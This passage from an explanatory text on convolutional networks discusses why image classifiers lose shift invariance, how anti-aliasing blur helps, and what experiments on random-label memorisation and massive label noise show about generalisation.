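In the second row, the shifted result is still a shifted copy of the original one. After skipping every second value, this is no longer true. The two outputs in the third row have different sums, so averaging over the whole picture at the end of the network would not remove the difference.

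Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs. When they shrank the photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, a shift no person would notice, the top answer changed up to 30% of the time. The changes were more frequent partly because the small photographs were unlike those the networks had trained on. With ordinary crops of full-size photographs, the answer changed about 6% of the time in three of the networks.

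Each step that skips positions makes exact invariance rarer. After all such steps, InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the answer unchanged.

The networks had trained on randomly shifted crops, which might have taught them to ignore shifts anyway. Azulay and Weiss found that this worked only for pictures similar to the training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for those, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical test pictures. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it, and almost every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet appears in a centred close-up. Training on shifted copies therefore teaches a network to ignore shifts in a narrower range of pictures than the architecture is supposed to guarantee.

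Zhang's remedy comes from signal processing, where engineers have long blurred a signal before keeping only some of its samples. The last row of the table applies a fixed blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ before it skips values. The two outputs are now closer together, and both add up to 3, so averaging the whole output would give the same value before and after the shift. The early digit readers from Bell Labs blurred slightly by averaging over 2×2 blocks. Max pooling later replaced averaging because it gave higher accuracy, but this removed the blur.

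The blur can be put back while keeping max pooling, and this adds no learned weights. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with a five-pixel blur classified two shifted versions of a picture the same way 2.1 percentage points more often. Blurring also raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur's width, although Zhang had expected accuracy to fall because blurring discards information. On ImageNet-C, it cut the network's mCE from 76.4% to 73.4%.

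The designed blur helped most when training had not included shifted pictures, which partly do the same job. Zhang trained a network on CIFAR-10 without them and tested it on randomly shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 87.4% without the blur and 93.0% with the widest blur. When training did include shifted pictures, the network reached 93.8% without any blur. The widest blur lowered this slightly to 93.2% but made the answers more consistent.

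Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for small photographs on a black background. Blurring would be enough if the rest of the network were linear, but nonlinear steps can bring the problem back. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.8 from the blurred values in the table and sets negative results to zero. The original then gives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, while the shifted version gives four zeros.

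On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained a network that never skips positions. Its answers did not change under any shift, but this approach takes too much computation for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a method that needs less computation and chooses which positions to keep based on their values. In the table, it could always keep the set with the larger sum, and the output would be 1 1 1 1 in both columns. This makes the answer exactly invariant as long as the picture wraps around at its edges, which real photographs don't.

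Zhang notes that designed features such as SIFT and wavelets also lose equivariance when a program computes them only at some positions. Computing them at every position avoids the problem, as it does in a network.

### Memorising random labels

Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a network can learn them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10's training pictures with random ones, so a network could learn them only by memorizing which picture had which label. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and two fully connected networks on the random labels, and also on the true ones. The table shows the results of training without altered copies of the pictures or weight decay.

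| Network | Random labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 100% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 99.3% | 50.5% |

All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Locality and weight sharing therefore do not prevent memorising. A convolutional network could even fit pictures made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the task.

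Networks of this size have more than enough weights to memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ pictures of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights would be enough. The networks in the table have between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

The usual safeguards against overfitting only partly prevented networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay, AlexNet could no longer memorise CIFAR-10's, but Inception and the fully connected networks still did. On ImageNet, the larger network still learned about 90% of the random labels with its safeguards in place.

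The second column shows what the architecture contributes. With true labels, the convolutional networks beat the fully connected ones by at least 23 points, although all of them could memorise the training data. Given real patterns, convolutional networks evidently tend to find solutions that also work on new pictures, but nobody fully understands why. Inception's accuracy dropped by 14 points from training to test pictures with true labels and by 90 with random ones. Its capacity was the same both times, so capacity cannot explain the difference between the two drops. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, since the learning method "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

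Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### A hundred wrong labels for each right one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled MNIST digits and added as many as 100 randomly labelled ones for each. With 100 random labels per correct one, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. A linear classifier got about 40% right, and fully connected networks scored between the two. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one.

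In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, more random labels meant fewer correct ones, but Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels the same. Random labels also favour no particular class, so in large numbers they roughly cancel out. With ten digits and 100 random labels per correct one, a picture of a 3 gets an average of 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong one.

That small lead is reliable only when there are many pictures. Take $N$ correctly labelled pictures that look alike to the network, with $\alpha$ random labels for each and $m$ classes. The correct class leads any other class by $N$ labels on average, and chance makes this lead vary by about

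$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha N}{m}}$$

With $m=10$ and $\alpha=100$, 20 correct labels give the correct class a lead of 20, but chance also makes that lead vary by 20, so a wrong class will often come out ahead. With 2,000 correct labels, the lead is 2,000 and the variation is only 200. To keep the same ratio of lead to variation, the number of correct labels, $N$, has to grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

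This rough calculation fits the measurements well. To read 90% of the digits, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Over a wider range, the number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to correct labels. The total number of labels grew much faster, from about 22,000 to 510,000.

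Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same pictures with different labels, which might have made memorising harder, since a network can't give one picture several answers. They got essentially the same results when every label had its own picture. That test started with 2,500 correctly labelled pictures, and MNIST has only enough pictures to add 23 random labels for each correct one.

The network also tolerated wrong labels that weren't completely random, with one wrong class more common than the others, as long as the correct label was still at least slightly more common. Larger batches helped because more of the errors cancel within each training step. Smaller learning rates also helped, and in Mori and Weber's model they reduced the remaining error caused by noisy labels.

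### Small and noisy together

When a small dataset has wrong labels, there are too few examples for the errors to cancel out, and the network has more than enough weights to memorise them. Choosing the training settings also becomes harder, because the few pictures held out for comparison include wrong labels too. Rolnick and colleagues warn that experts still have to check the test set's labels, even when the training set is very large.

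The hidden-pattern task from the section on constructed tasks shows how the problems multiply. There, a designer's kernel with a squared error of $b^2$ competed with one learned by averaging $n$ examples of $d$ pixels, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, those examples enter the average with the wrong sign, and it shrinks to $1-2p$ times the pattern while the pixel noise stays the same. The learned kernel then becomes the better one only when roughly

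$$n>\frac{\sigma^2 d}{b^2\,(1-2p)^2}$$

The table extends the earlier example with 25 pixels and $b^2=0.1$.

| Pixel noise ($\sigma$) | Wrong labels | Examples needed to beat the designed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 250 |
| 1 | 30% | about 1,600 |
| 2 | None | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30% | about 6,300 |

The designed kernel has the same error in every row because its design used neither the pixels nor the labels of the training set. The same would be true of a pretrained feature. Wrong labels can still harm the classifier that uses such features, but a network trained from scratch also learns its features from those labels.

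The calculation assumes random errors and a designer with a good idea of the pattern, so real datasets may behave differently. Rolnick and colleagues did not test hand-designed features. The closest evidence from real data comes from the recordings of imagined movement, where the signals and labels are unreliable. The networks were furthest behind the Riemannian methods on the two of these datasets with the fewest trials per class, although better tuning might have narrowed the gap.
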